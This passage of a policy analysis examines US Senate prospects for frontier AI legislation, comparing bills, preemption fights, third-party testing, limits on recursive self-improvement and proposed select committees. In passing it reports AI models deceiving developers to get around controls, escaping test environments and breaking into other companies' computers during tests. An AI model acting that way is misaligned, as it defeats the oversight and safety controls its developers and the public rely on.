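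Schumer in 2023 and 2024 and Thune in 2026 both worked personally on AI legislation as majority leaders, and neither got a law on frontier models passed. This also weakens Hickenlooper's argument about leadership, because it shows that having a leader with a plan, while possibly necessary, has not been enough.

### The 60-vote threshold

An AI safety bill will need four Republican votes to get past a filibuster, even if all 56 members of the new caucus support it. Hawley is one possibility. John Kennedy of Louisiana may be another, since he planned a bill that would make developers build a shutdown mechanism into their systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Winning over four Republicans is much easier than winning over the 13 whom Democrats would have needed in the outgoing Senate.

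Democrats have also used the threshold to block a House-passed bill meant to protect households from the energy costs of data centers, because they thought the bill did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. So the Senate has failed to act in some cases because one party or the other chose to wait for a better bill.

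### Preemption

The most persistent disagreement is over preemption, which means federal law overriding state law. Congress can write an AI law as a floor, which sets minimum rules and lets states go further, or as a ceiling, which stops states from adding their own.

Supporters of preemption say that a company should not have to follow dozens of different state laws to release one model. Cruz calls the state laws a "burgeoning patchwork" and links the issue to competition with China. Opponents reply that the states have acted while Congress has not. In September 2026 alone, California set up systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. A weak federal law that preempts state laws could leave the public less protected than it is now. A coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund made this argument in a letter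 to Thune and Schumer, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition asked for binding federal standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further.

The Senate has voted once on preempting state AI laws. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws into Trump's main budget bill, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, joined the majority once it was clear he would lose. The moratorium also came with no federal safety rules in return for preemption.

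A deal that trades preemption for strong federal rules is harder to rule out. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Her position leaves room for a deal in principle, but negotiators would have to agree on how strong the federal rules must be, which state laws they would replace and for how long. The main bipartisan House bill would preempt only state laws on AI development, for three years, and it still drew heavy opposition.

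### The White House

Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. On December 11, 2025, after Republicans failed to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill, he signed an executive order against those he considers too burdensome. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify them and withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI rules, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

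An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration still needs Congress or the courts to do so. This gives Republicans a reason to negotiate. But if the administration thinks it can defeat state laws in court, it has less reason to accept federal safety rules in exchange for preemption.

By September 2026 Trump was openly hostile to AI regulation. He dismissed the warnings about AI as a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail it needs is a strong and smart president. On September 29 he and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord in which the companies promised internal controls and independent auditors. The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but it sets no date. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that a separate AI framework, which Trump had ordered earlier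 in the year, was still unreleased in October, when two Democratic senators asked officials how much the industry had influenced it.

Besides raising the threat of a veto, the president's position makes it politically riskier for Republican senators to support a bill. Hawley has been willing to take that risk. Thom Tillis of North Carolina also rejected the word "hoax", but he wanted the industry to write the first rules, and he is retiring.

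### Divisions among Democrats

Democrats agree that AI needs regulation, but disagree about how much and what they would give up to get it. In June 2026 Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts published a draft bill with a Republican, Jay Obernolte. A commission of House Democrats rejected it the same day, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment", according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Yet in September the party's House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, cited Trahan's work as an example of what Democrats were doing on AI.

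Senate Democrats are similarly divided. Klobuchar was negotiating with Thune and Cruz, while Cantwell, her party's senior member on the committee, was outside the talks and argued against a light-touch law. Bernie Sanders wants to ban artificial superintelligence and give the federal government a 50% stake in the major AI firms. In *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, Touchberry (2026) found lawmakers "all over the map" even within their own parties.

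These differences will be a bigger problem for Democrats when they are in the majority. For each Democrat who votes against an AI bill, the bill needs one more Republican to reach 60 votes, and a bill strong enough to win Sanders's vote may well lose the Republicans it needs.

### How much delay could a new committee remove?

The roadmap failed for lack of follow-through, and a select committee could help most with that problem. It would still exist after publishing its recommendations, and its members could keep pressing the standing committees to act on them. If the Senate let it write bills, it could also combine competing proposals. It could hold its hearings in public, as Hickok and Rotenberg want, and give more senators the technical knowledge to judge what companies tell them.

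A select committee could also speed up investigations. Democrats in the minority could only ask the White House for its framework, while a committee with subpoena power can demand it. But the standing committees also have that power, so a select committee would mainly provide more time and staff for investigations.

A select committee would not remove the larger causes of delay. It cannot supply four Republican votes or stop Trump from vetoing a bill. It might help senators compromise on preemption, but only if they wanted to, and Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz already had a place to negotiate. A dedicated group might not unite the Democrats either. The House commission that rejected Trahan's draft had spent months consulting companies, unions and advocacy groups on AI, and it still ended up in a public dispute with one of the party's leading AI legislators.

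A new committee could even add delay if it had to hire staff and settle its jurisdiction first. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill needs neither step. Democrats reelected Schumer as their leader on December 1, so once the two senators reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, he could schedule a vote to take it up. Senators would then have to show whether 60 of them support mandatory testing.

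## What rules does the letter want the next majority leader to pursue?

Hickenlooper asks for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation". He says it should include support for third-party evaluation (testing by assessors independent of the developer), protection against cyberattacks and biological threats, and "clear rules of the road" for AI companies. He is more tentative when he asks senators to "examine" how to promote competition and open-source innovation, and to "consider" banning recursive self-improvement, the most drastic idea on the list. He doesn't name a bill, an agency or a penalty.

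Other members of Congress have proposed more specific rules. On the day of Hickenlooper's letter, two House Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline of a bill called the SAFE AI Act. Targeted News Service carried their announcement of the draft text on December 2. Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she first wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, and Senator Adam Schiff of California has introduced the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

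Maria Cantwell, who may chair the Commerce Committee again in January, published a six-point framework in October. The framework has no legislative text, but Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that it could become more than one bill.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Power to stop a model | Recursive self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
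| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce secretary could block release | Regulator could limit the pace of progress and require human oversight |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | Government could block dangerous models | No direct limit |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Every advanced model would need approval before release | No direct limit |
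| Cantwell's framework | Government and third parties | Undecided | Closer review, and reports of unsafe cases |

### Airplanes and nuclear weapons

Hickenlooper came closest to describing a model for regulation in his *Fortune* interview with Diane Brady. "We regulate nuclear weapons," he said, and "We have regulations before an airplane can go into service." He wanted senators to work out which "fundamental safeguards and guardrails" AI needs.

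The two comparisons lead to very different laws. A manufacturer has to show the Federal Aviation Administration that a new design meets detailed safety standards before an airline can fly passengers in it. The MONITOR Act is the closest equivalent for AI. Nuclear weapons belong to the government, and no private company can get a license to sell one. Hickenlooper presumably doesn't want the government to take over frontier models, since in the same interview he approved of how fast the companies are moving.

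Civilian nuclear safety is a more useful comparison. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a scale of hazard levels for AI, modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level would require its own safeguards, so a developer would face stricter rules as its models became more dangerous.

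An approval system can look strict and still depend heavily on the company seeking approval. In aviation, the FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking, an arrangement Congress tightened in 2020 after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. AI regulators would have a harder job, because engineers know far more about testing a wing than anyone knows about testing a frontier model.

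### Third-party evaluation

Hickenlooper had been working on outside audits of AI for more than two years when he wrote the letter. In a speech at the University of Colorado in February 2024, he called for a "trust, but verify" approach, with qualified outsiders auditing AI companies' claims about their systems. That July, he and Republican Shelley Moore Capito introduced the VET AI Act. The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to write voluntary guidelines for evaluators. The bill would also set up a committee to recommend how evaluators could qualify for certification.

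He also co-sponsored the Future of AI Innovation Act, first in 2024 and again when its sponsors reintroduced it. The new version would authorize the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST office that tests AI models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads*. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, objected in its *CAIP Statement on the Release of the Future of AI Innovation Act* that the original bill relied "exclusively on voluntary standards", which companies in a race could ignore. The VET AI Act has the same weakness.

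In the letter, Hickenlooper asks for policies that "support a robust third-party evaluation ecosystem". Either a voluntary program or compulsory testing would fit that wording. A law would have to specify which developers need an evaluation, at what stage, how much access the evaluator gets, and what happens when a model does badly.

It would also have to say who chooses and pays the evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) points out that safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on vendors the companies select. A vendor that hopes for another contract has a reason to judge the company leniently. The federation wants a clearinghouse to accredit evaluators, help fund them and protect their independence. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) instead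 proposes that developers choose among accredited verifiers but also undergo audits that the government assigns.

The FRONTIER Act would license private verifiers. King, in *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*, supports this because verifiers can update their methods as AI changes, while Congress would struggle to keep updating detailed technical standards in a statute. Under the July version of the bill, verifiers would judge whether each very large developer had an adequate plan for reducing catastrophic risk. That gives them a lot of discretion, and the revised bill still has no binding federal safety standards for them to apply.

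Government testing may be the better choice while there are so few companies to test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of one proposed framework, counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. But it warns that a testing requirement is only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools. Under the proposed framework, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline.

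Cantwell would use both federal agencies and outside groups. She has argued that federal agencies must lead the testing of frontier models, with help from the national laboratories and experts in cybersecurity and biodefense, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. One of her committee aides told Roll Call that testing whether a model can design a nuclear or biological weapon might need national security expertise, while an outside group could test whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. This division is sensible because a private evaluator can't easily get classified information about weapons, but it can keep working if an administration loses interest in testing.

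Some outside auditing may begin before Congress acts. Hashim and colleagues reported that the SI Force, a White House body, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. A new law could then focus on how good and independent the auditors are.

### Cyber and biological risk

Hickenlooper wants policies that "mitigate national security challenges like cyber and biorisk". "Mitigate" could mean testing models, restricting who can use them, or paying for better computer security at hospitals. CAISI already tests for both kinds of risk, so the bill to authorize it is again his most relevant earlier work.

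A law would have to set the hazard level at which a model counts as dangerous and specify what the developer must do once a model reaches it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would have NIST, the national laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies set these levels, publish them within six months and check them against real incidents.

Thresholds are especially awkward for cyberattacks, because a model that finds flaws in software helps attackers break in and also helps owners repair the flaws first. If Congress blocked every model with strong hacking skills, defenders would lose those models too, while criminals could turn to foreign ones. Cantwell's framework partly addresses this with a section on "defensive AI", which would have government and industry work together against AI-powered attacks and federal agencies help states and cities protect essential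 services. Defending against biological weapons is slower, because a vaccine takes months to develop, while a software repair may take hours. The case is therefore stronger for restricting access to a model's most dangerous biological knowledge and for screening DNA orders, which doesn't require any change to the model.

### Holding companies accountable

"Clear rules of the road" is the vaguest item on the list. In 2023 Hickenlooper co-sponsored John Thune and Amy Klobuchar's AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, under which companies would have self-certified that their highest-risk systems met federal standards. He now appears to want something tougher, but he doesn't say whether he would add fines, lawsuits or criminal charges.

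Incident reporting shows how much detail a clear rule needs. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes four kinds of "critical safety incident" in the July bill: someone accesses or copies out a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without authorization; a catastrophic risk causes actual harm; the developer loses control of the model; or the model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count, which is useful because otherwise the companies that tested hardest would have the most incidents to report.

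The SAFE AI Act is the toughest of the three bills on legal liability. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers during a test, as Jacobs says models have done, ordinary negligence law would require the victim to show that the developer had been careless, using evidence that is mostly in the developer's hands. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs also promises civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models".

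Cantwell has not yet chosen an enforcement mechanism. Her aide said it would be worked out in negotiations and could include civil or criminal penalties. Leaving it open may help her find Republican partners, but companies can't judge how seriously to take a rule until they know the penalty for breaking it.

### Competition and open-source innovation

Hickenlooper asks senators to examine how "best to promote" both, which suggests he already thinks both are good. The usual arguments are that a few rich companies should not control a technology this important, and that open models let universities and small firms build on them without permission.

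Safety rules can hurt competition because a company with billions of dollars can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than a start-up can. Most proposals therefore put the heaviest duties on the largest developers. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines "AI-related development expenditures", a measure that would let regulators sort developers by size. The July text counts spending on security and evaluation as well as training. If Congress used that total as a threshold, a company could cross it partly by spending more on safety.

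Open models are a harder problem because once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, remove the safeguards and keep using them, and the government cannot recall the copies. An emergency order would therefore do little after publication. Cantwell's framework would require federal standards to address open-source models but does not specify how. One option is to require the strictest testing before a developer publishes the weights of a very capable model, and to leave smaller models alone. This would protect most open-source work, but Hickenlooper might still have to choose between open innovation and biosecurity for the most capable models.

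### What would a ban on recursive self-improvement cover?

Hickenlooper wants to stop AI systems from "autonomously advancing beyond our ability to control them". He was more hesitant in the interview, where he said, "Maybe we don't need recursive learning, unlimited." He doesn't say whether he prefers to limit recursive learning or ban it.

He doesn't define recursive self-improvement either. A law could not use his stated aim as the definition, because nobody can be sure that a system has advanced beyond control until it has. The law would have to describe conduct that an inspector could recognize before then.

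Companies already use AI to improve AI. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, had sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, which cut training time by 1%. In a literal sense Gemini had improved itself, although engineers chose the problem and decided whether to use the solution. A broad ban on the practice would cover that work, and could also cover a programmer who asks a chatbot to fix training code, a model that writes practice problems for a later model, and a model that grades another model's answers. It would also hinder safety researchers, who use AI to search for dangerous behavior in new models.

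Cantwell's framework would require developers to report "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction. This would exempt the programmer and the AlphaEvolve engineers. But a company could instruct a thousand AI agents to build a better model and then leave them alone for a month. That work could also be exempt because a human gave the initial instruction, even though the agents did all the research.

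The SAFE AI Act would instead let CAISI require a company to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", and to set and obey limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow or on what goes into developing them. Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The Act is the most workable federal version of Hickenlooper's idea so far, because officials could tighten the limits as the danger grew without shutting down ordinary AI-assisted work.

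The definition of "meaningful" would matter a lot. If agents propose 5,000 changes to a model's code in a day, a person who approves them all has not reviewed them. CAISI might do better to require human decisions at a few important points, such as before a large training run starts or before a new model gets access to the company's research systems.

SAFE would also allow CAISI to impose these limits without requiring it to, so an administration that dislikes AI regulation could decline to use the power. Most of the bill's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until July 2028. The power to order an emergency halt would take effect almost immediately.

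### How could anyone check?

A company can use a new model in its own research for months without releasing it, so tests before public release would come too late to enforce a ban. SAFE would have evaluators test models both before a company uses them internally and before release. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill also covers "automated AI development capabilities", according to the text on congress.wiki. Such tests can establish that a model can do AI research, but an inspector would still need to check whether the company lets it do so unsupervised.

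The company's own reports are one source of evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation would require developers to tell the government confidentially how far they had automated their research, every quarter and whenever something important changed. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, described the plan as a way to give Washington a closer look at AI's part in building new models. Useful measures might include the share of experiments that AI agents design and the number of hours they work without a person stepping in. The reports would be weak evidence unless auditors could compare them with the company's internal logs.

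Computing power is easier to measure. On December 7 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and state senator Josh Becker introduced a bill to limit the share of computing power that the largest AI labs can devote to recursive self-improvement. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs, require independent verification of monthly safety reports, and have the state's emergency services office adjust the caps every quarter. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reported that the wider package would establish a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards, stronger human oversight and emergency shutdown plans. A cap would amount to a moratorium only if it were set at zero.

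A cap on the share would still let a company do more research as it adds chips. A 10 percent cap allows 10,000 chips if the company has 100,000, but 100,000 if it builds more data centers and has a million. Better software can also get more research out of each chip. Quarterly adjustments could correct for both. Inspectors would still have to decide which work counts, because the same chips might run a coding agent that fixes a shopping website in the morning and one that redesigns a training method in the afternoon.

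Employees would be the most likely to notice cheating. Congress has handled the reporting of incidents unevenly. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* criticized the July FRONTIER Act for letting members of the public report incidents confidentially while not protecting whistleblowers from losing their jobs. A ban would need that protection more than most AI rules, because so little of the conduct it forbids is visible from outside.

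### Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a narrower restriction in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He would combine this with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training.

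The wait would slow the feedback loop without banning it. Even if each generation took no time to build, a company that had to wait 60 to 90 days between generations could complete only about four to six a year. Evaluators could use the wait to study each model before it was used to develop the next one. Researchers could keep using older models, so ordinary AI-assisted work would continue.

Congress would have to define "much stronger", and a company could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements. The fixed period could also end before the evaluators had finished, so they would still need the separate power to block a model that worried them. Inspectors would need to verify that nobody was using the new model for research during the wait, which is also a problem with a ban.

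Other critics distrust the source. Republican Representative Thomas Massie complained that technology executives write the laws that regulate them (Newsweek, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026). Anthropic has given them some reason for suspicion. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged a draft that the company had circulated to lawmakers much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are now. But the wait would delay Anthropic as well as its competitors, so this objection applies more to the leaked draft than to the wait.

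### Sanders's pause

Sanders wants to go much further. His September bill would make the ban on superintelligence permanent and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). He has since called AI a national emergency and asked Congress to pause advanced AI.

A pause would cover more than a ban on recursive self-improvement, since it would stop companies from developing more powerful models even if people did all the research. It would be easier to check in one respect, because inspectors could look for large training runs without working out how much of the research AI had done. Congress would still have to define "advanced" and say what would end the pause. Without a condition for ending it, a pause might last indefinitely or end before anyone had solved the problem it was meant to address.

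Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, told Newsweek it was uncertain whether a legal mechanism exists for an industry-wide federal slowdown. This is a stronger objection to a president acting alone than to Sanders's request, because Congress has broad power over interstate commerce and could probably create one. O'Connor expected narrower restraints, such as product liability and tighter export controls.

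The main objection is that China would continue while American companies stopped. Amodei says he would be open to a verifiable pause if it were "truly global" and included China, but he thinks that unlikely. He would rather restrict chip exports, improve security at the labs and crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. He hopes these measures would slow China enough to let democracies proceed more carefully.

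The same objection applies to Hickenlooper's ban. If it bound only American companies, they could lose the lead he wants them to keep. A limit that officials could adjust, like the one in the SAFE AI Act, would fit better with his wish to stay ahead and with the word "unlimited," which he used in the interview.

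## What kind of select committee is proposed?

Hickenlooper writes that the moment "requires more than just legislation" and asks senators to consider a committee with enough power and resources to help them keep pace with AI. He hopes it would complement the existing committees and keep a "constant spotlight" on the subject. He leaves nearly every practical question about the committee open. In the text that his Senate office published, he doesn't specify its size, chair or jurisdiction, or how many seats each party would get. He also doesn't mention subpoenas, a budget, staff or an end date, or say whether the committee could write bills.

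His word "complement" suggests that Commerce, Judiciary and the other standing committees would keep their bills, and "constant" suggests that he wants the select committee to last for years. "Power" probably means subpoena power. So he seems to have in mind a long-lived committee that investigates AI and publicizes its findings, while the standing committees write the laws. But this is a lot to infer from about sixty words, and another senator could endorse the same passage while picturing a committee that drafts the country's main AI law.

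The vagueness is understandable in a letter meant to open a debate, since a detailed plan would have given 55 colleagues more to object to. But senators who like the idea of a committee may therefore disagree about what the letter proposes.

### What the missing details would decide

The Senate would have to settle most of these details in the resolution that creates the committee, and some of them would greatly affect what the committee could do. For example, Hickenlooper's description fits both a committee of eight Democrats and seven Republicans and one with seven members from each party. If a simple majority could issue a subpoena, Democrats could demand documents from the White House without any Republican votes on the first committee, but would need at least one on the second.

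Subpoena power matters more for AI than for many subjects because a few companies hold much of the evidence, such as the internal logs that would show how far a lab has automated its own research. Without subpoenas, the committee would depend on what executives chose to tell it, as senators did at Schumer's Insight Forums.

The committee's jurisdiction would determine how it spent its time. If the Senate confined it to frontier models, it could devote most of its hearings to testing, cyberattacks and loss of control. A committee for all of AI would also have to deal with data centers, deepfakes, chip exports and chatbots for children, and senators would probably be tempted to focus on whichever of these was in the news. The letter offers no guidance on how broad the jurisdiction should be, since Hickenlooper worries about both farmers' water and self-improving AI.

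"Resources" would mostly mean people. To question a company about its safety tests, a senator needs staff who can read the results and notice what the company didn't test. AI companies can pay them many times what the Senate does, so the committee might have to borrow experts from the national laboratories or from CAISI. Some would need security clearances, because the most serious evidence on cyberattacks and biological weapons is often classified. The committee would have to hear that evidence in private, which limits how constant the spotlight could be.

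### Gallego's proposal

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, made a fuller proposal than Hickenlooper's in September 2026, when he wrote to Thune and Schumer asking them to support a bipartisan select committee that would start work with the next Congress. In *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, his office linked the request to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that companies were rushing to build AI that could improve itself and destroy humanity. The announcement also cited Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist at Anthropic, who had put the chance of AI destroying humanity within a decade at more than 10%.

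Gallego didn't ask the two leaders to accept that number. He argued that Congress could act without settling experts' disagreements about timelines and probabilities, because both the dangers and the benefits were large enough to need a response. He cited an estimate that AI could add nearly $7 trillion to the world economy over ten years.

Hickenlooper wanted the committee to be bipartisan in both membership and leadership. Both parties already have seats on the Senate's committees, so bipartisan leadership would be the bigger change. On an ordinary committee, the majority's chair largely controls the agenda, and the ranking member can do little more than object. Bipartisan leadership could mean co-chairs who had to agree on every hearing, which would give Republicans a veto. It could also mean a vice chair from the minority, as on the Intelligence Committee, who would have much less control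 than a co-chair.

Gallego also asked for subpoena power and gave the committee a long list of work:

- hearings on national security concerns
- AI's effect on workers and the economy
- risks to children, consumers, privacy, civil rights, elections and critical infrastructure
- the energy and infrastructure that AI needs
- how to set safeguards while keeping the United States in the lead

The committee's proposed subjects are close to those Schumer's forums covered in 2023, and they would overlap with the work of most of the committees that already handle AI. Self-improving AI is not listed by name, although Coxon's warning about it prompted the letter. It could come under national security or safeguards, but a committee with so many subjects might take a long time to reach it.

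In September, Gallego wanted the committee to produce "actionable legislative recommendations". Other committees would presumably have had to turn these into law, as with the 2024 roadmap.

In an interview on November 24, he went further and proposed a single select committee that he said could write laws within six months (The Phoenix Focal, *Gallego Calls for Ban on Self-Learning AI, Pre-Release Safety Tests*, 2026). He blamed the Senate's difficulty with technology on "the institution" rather than the age of its members.

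Six months from the opening of the new Congress on January 3 would be early July 2027. This looks optimistic, since Schumer's group took eleven months to get from its first announcement to a roadmap with no bills in it. But a new committee could start from the FRONTIER, SAFE and MONITOR texts and from Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, none of which existed in 2023. Agreeing on a draft by July seems possible, though passing it by then seems less likely.

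It isn't clear from the interview whether the select committee would take AI bills away from the standing committees or only draft text for them to consider. Taking over the bills would save the most time, because senators could settle competing versions in one place, but it would be hard to reconcile with Hickenlooper's hope that the committee would "complement" the others.

### Luján's proposal

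Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made his own appeal to Thune and Schumer on September 28. Targeted News Service carried his announcement the next day, under a headline that called for a "Bipartisan Select Committee on AI". According to Keith, Luján argued that Congress dates from the founding of the country and that its laws and oversight arrangements are changing more slowly than AI. He wanted a dedicated institution that could keep up and coordinate policy.

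Coordinating AI legislation is a smaller job than writing it. As the work is now divided, Commerce might define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, while Armed Services defined one by what it can do. A developer could then fall under one law and outside the other for no good reason. A coordinating committee could catch this early and ask the two chairs to agree, without taking a bill from either of them. Luján's idea is therefore closer to Hickenlooper's than to the committee Gallego described in November. Luján and Hickenlooper have both worked on AI within the Commerce Committee, which may be why neither talks about replacing it.

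| Senator | Structure | Mandate | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hickenlooper | Works alongside existing committees; size, party balance, chair and duration not stated | Help the Senate keep pace with AI and keep attention on it | "Power and resources"; subpoenas and bill-writing not stated |
| Gallego | Bipartisan membership and leadership, from the start of the next Congress | Hearings and study on a long list of subjects, leading to legislative recommendations | Subpoenas; in November, also writing laws within six months |
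| Luján | Bipartisan | Help Congress keep pace with AI and coordinate policy | No detail in published summaries |

All three senators would keep the committee inside the Senate, unlike Van Hollen, who proposed a joint committee with the House.

### A bipartisan committee or a Democratic one?

The proposals differ mainly in who would benefit from the committee. Gallego and Luján asked the leaders of both parties for a bipartisan body. Hickenlooper, whose letter never uses the word "bipartisan", hopes the committee will help by "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust to act in their best interests".

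Timing explains some of this. In September, Thune's Republicans held the majority and nobody knew who would win in November, so shared leadership would have protected the Democrats if they lost. By the time Hickenlooper wrote, they had won. Gallego would show a stronger commitment to sharing leadership with Republicans if he still wanted it now that his party doesn't need the protection, but The Phoenix Focal's account of his November interview doesn't make clear whether he does.

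Gallego has also been partisan on AI. In mid-September he accused Trump of dismissing the need for meaningful guardrails, according to *Gallego Warns AI Could Become 'Monster on the Loose'* (2026) on Blog for Arizona, an openly liberal site. Hickenlooper has often worked with Republicans, so it would be a mistake to read one phrase in his letter as a plan to shut them out. He and Luján sponsored the 2023 accountability bill with the Republicans Thune, Roger Wicker and Shelley Moore Capito, as Luján's office announced in *Luján, Thune, Klobuchar Lead Commerce Committee Colleagues in Introducing Bipartisan AI Bill* (2023).

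Still, the phrase points to a conflict. If Republicans help lead the committee and it produces a good law, both parties can take credit, and voters have less reason to prefer Democrats on AI. Democrats could instead use the hearings to show Republicans siding with AI companies. That may win Democrats more trust, but it will be harder to get the four Republican votes they need to end a filibuster. A Republican senator deciding whether to join would want to know which the Democrats intended, especially with a presidential election less than two years away.

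The hearings might, however, win Republican votes through public pressure. Most Republican voters opposed a data center in their own area, and a senator who has to defend an AI company on television may decide that accepting a testing law is easier. Politicians also expect each other to seek credit, so Hickenlooper's phrase probably didn't shock anyone. The committee's rules and first few investigations would probably matter much more to Republicans than anything in the letter.

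Those investigations could quickly become partisan. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what lawmakers say they will investigate once Democrats have subpoena power in January. Its categories include White House ties to industry, Elon Musk's companies and immigration authorities' use of surveillance, as well as AI companies and data centers. On November 23, after Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as its chief executive, the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, promised a "wide-ranging investigation" of the company and of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The paper lists Schumer and Gallego in the same entry. Arizona Democrats have accused Trump of corruption over his part in Huang's return. There may be good reasons to investigate all this, but Republicans would be reluctant to join a select committee if they expected it to begin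 with these subjects.

Some Republicans might join a different kind of committee. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI in September, but warned that regulation might not happen quickly. Mike Rounds, who worked on Schumer's roadmap, has since joined Maria Cantwell in urging White House officials to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber defense, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Luján worked with the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Jim Risch on the TEST AI Act of 2025, which would set up a working group to guide standards for testing AI, according to Capitol Releases, an archive of congressional press releases. Josh Hawley has gone further than any of them and pressed for a vote on mandatory testing. But signing a letter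 to the administration or sponsoring a bill is a much smaller step than voting to subpoena the administration.

Giving Republicans a share of the leadership would make the committee safer for them to join, but if both parties had to approve each subpoena, Republicans could stop the committee from demanding the White House's unpublished AI framework. One way around this would be to leave Nvidia and the White House to the standing committees, where Democrats will have the majority anyway, and give the select committee a narrower job on frontier models with shared leadership. Republicans would then have less to fear from the select committee, and Democrats could still investigate the administration.

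This is also why Hickenlooper's appeal to party advantage seems a weak argument for a new committee. Hearings in the standing committees can draw attention to AI and show voters where the party stands. Democrats still lack a regular forum where enough Republicans have a stake in writing a law, and Gallego's September proposal comes closest to offering one.

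## How would the Senate create the committee, and what have earlier ones achieved?

The Senate creates a select committee by adopting a simple resolution, which the House doesn't vote on and the president can't veto, so creating the committee would be easier than passing any of the AI bills. But Republicans could filibuster the resolution, and Democrats would then need four Republican votes, just as they would for a bill.

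Any senator can write the resolution, usually with help from the Senate's own drafting lawyers. Much of the text already exists in the resolutions that created earlier committees. The Senate Committee on Rules and Administration's *Authority and Rules of Senate Special Investigatory Committees and Other Senate Entities* (1998) reprints the founding resolutions of the Senate's special investigations from 1973 onward, including those for the committee that investigated the Watergate scandal and the one under Frank Church that investigated the intelligence agencies. The senators who wrote the Church resolution in 1975 took most of its list of powers almost word for word from the 1973 Watergate resolution, and senators could do the same for an AI resolution.

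The Senate could call the committee "select" or "special". The two kinds are practically indistinguishable, according to the *Committees* chapter of Riddick's Senate Procedure (1992), the official guide to the Senate's precedents.

### From draft to vote

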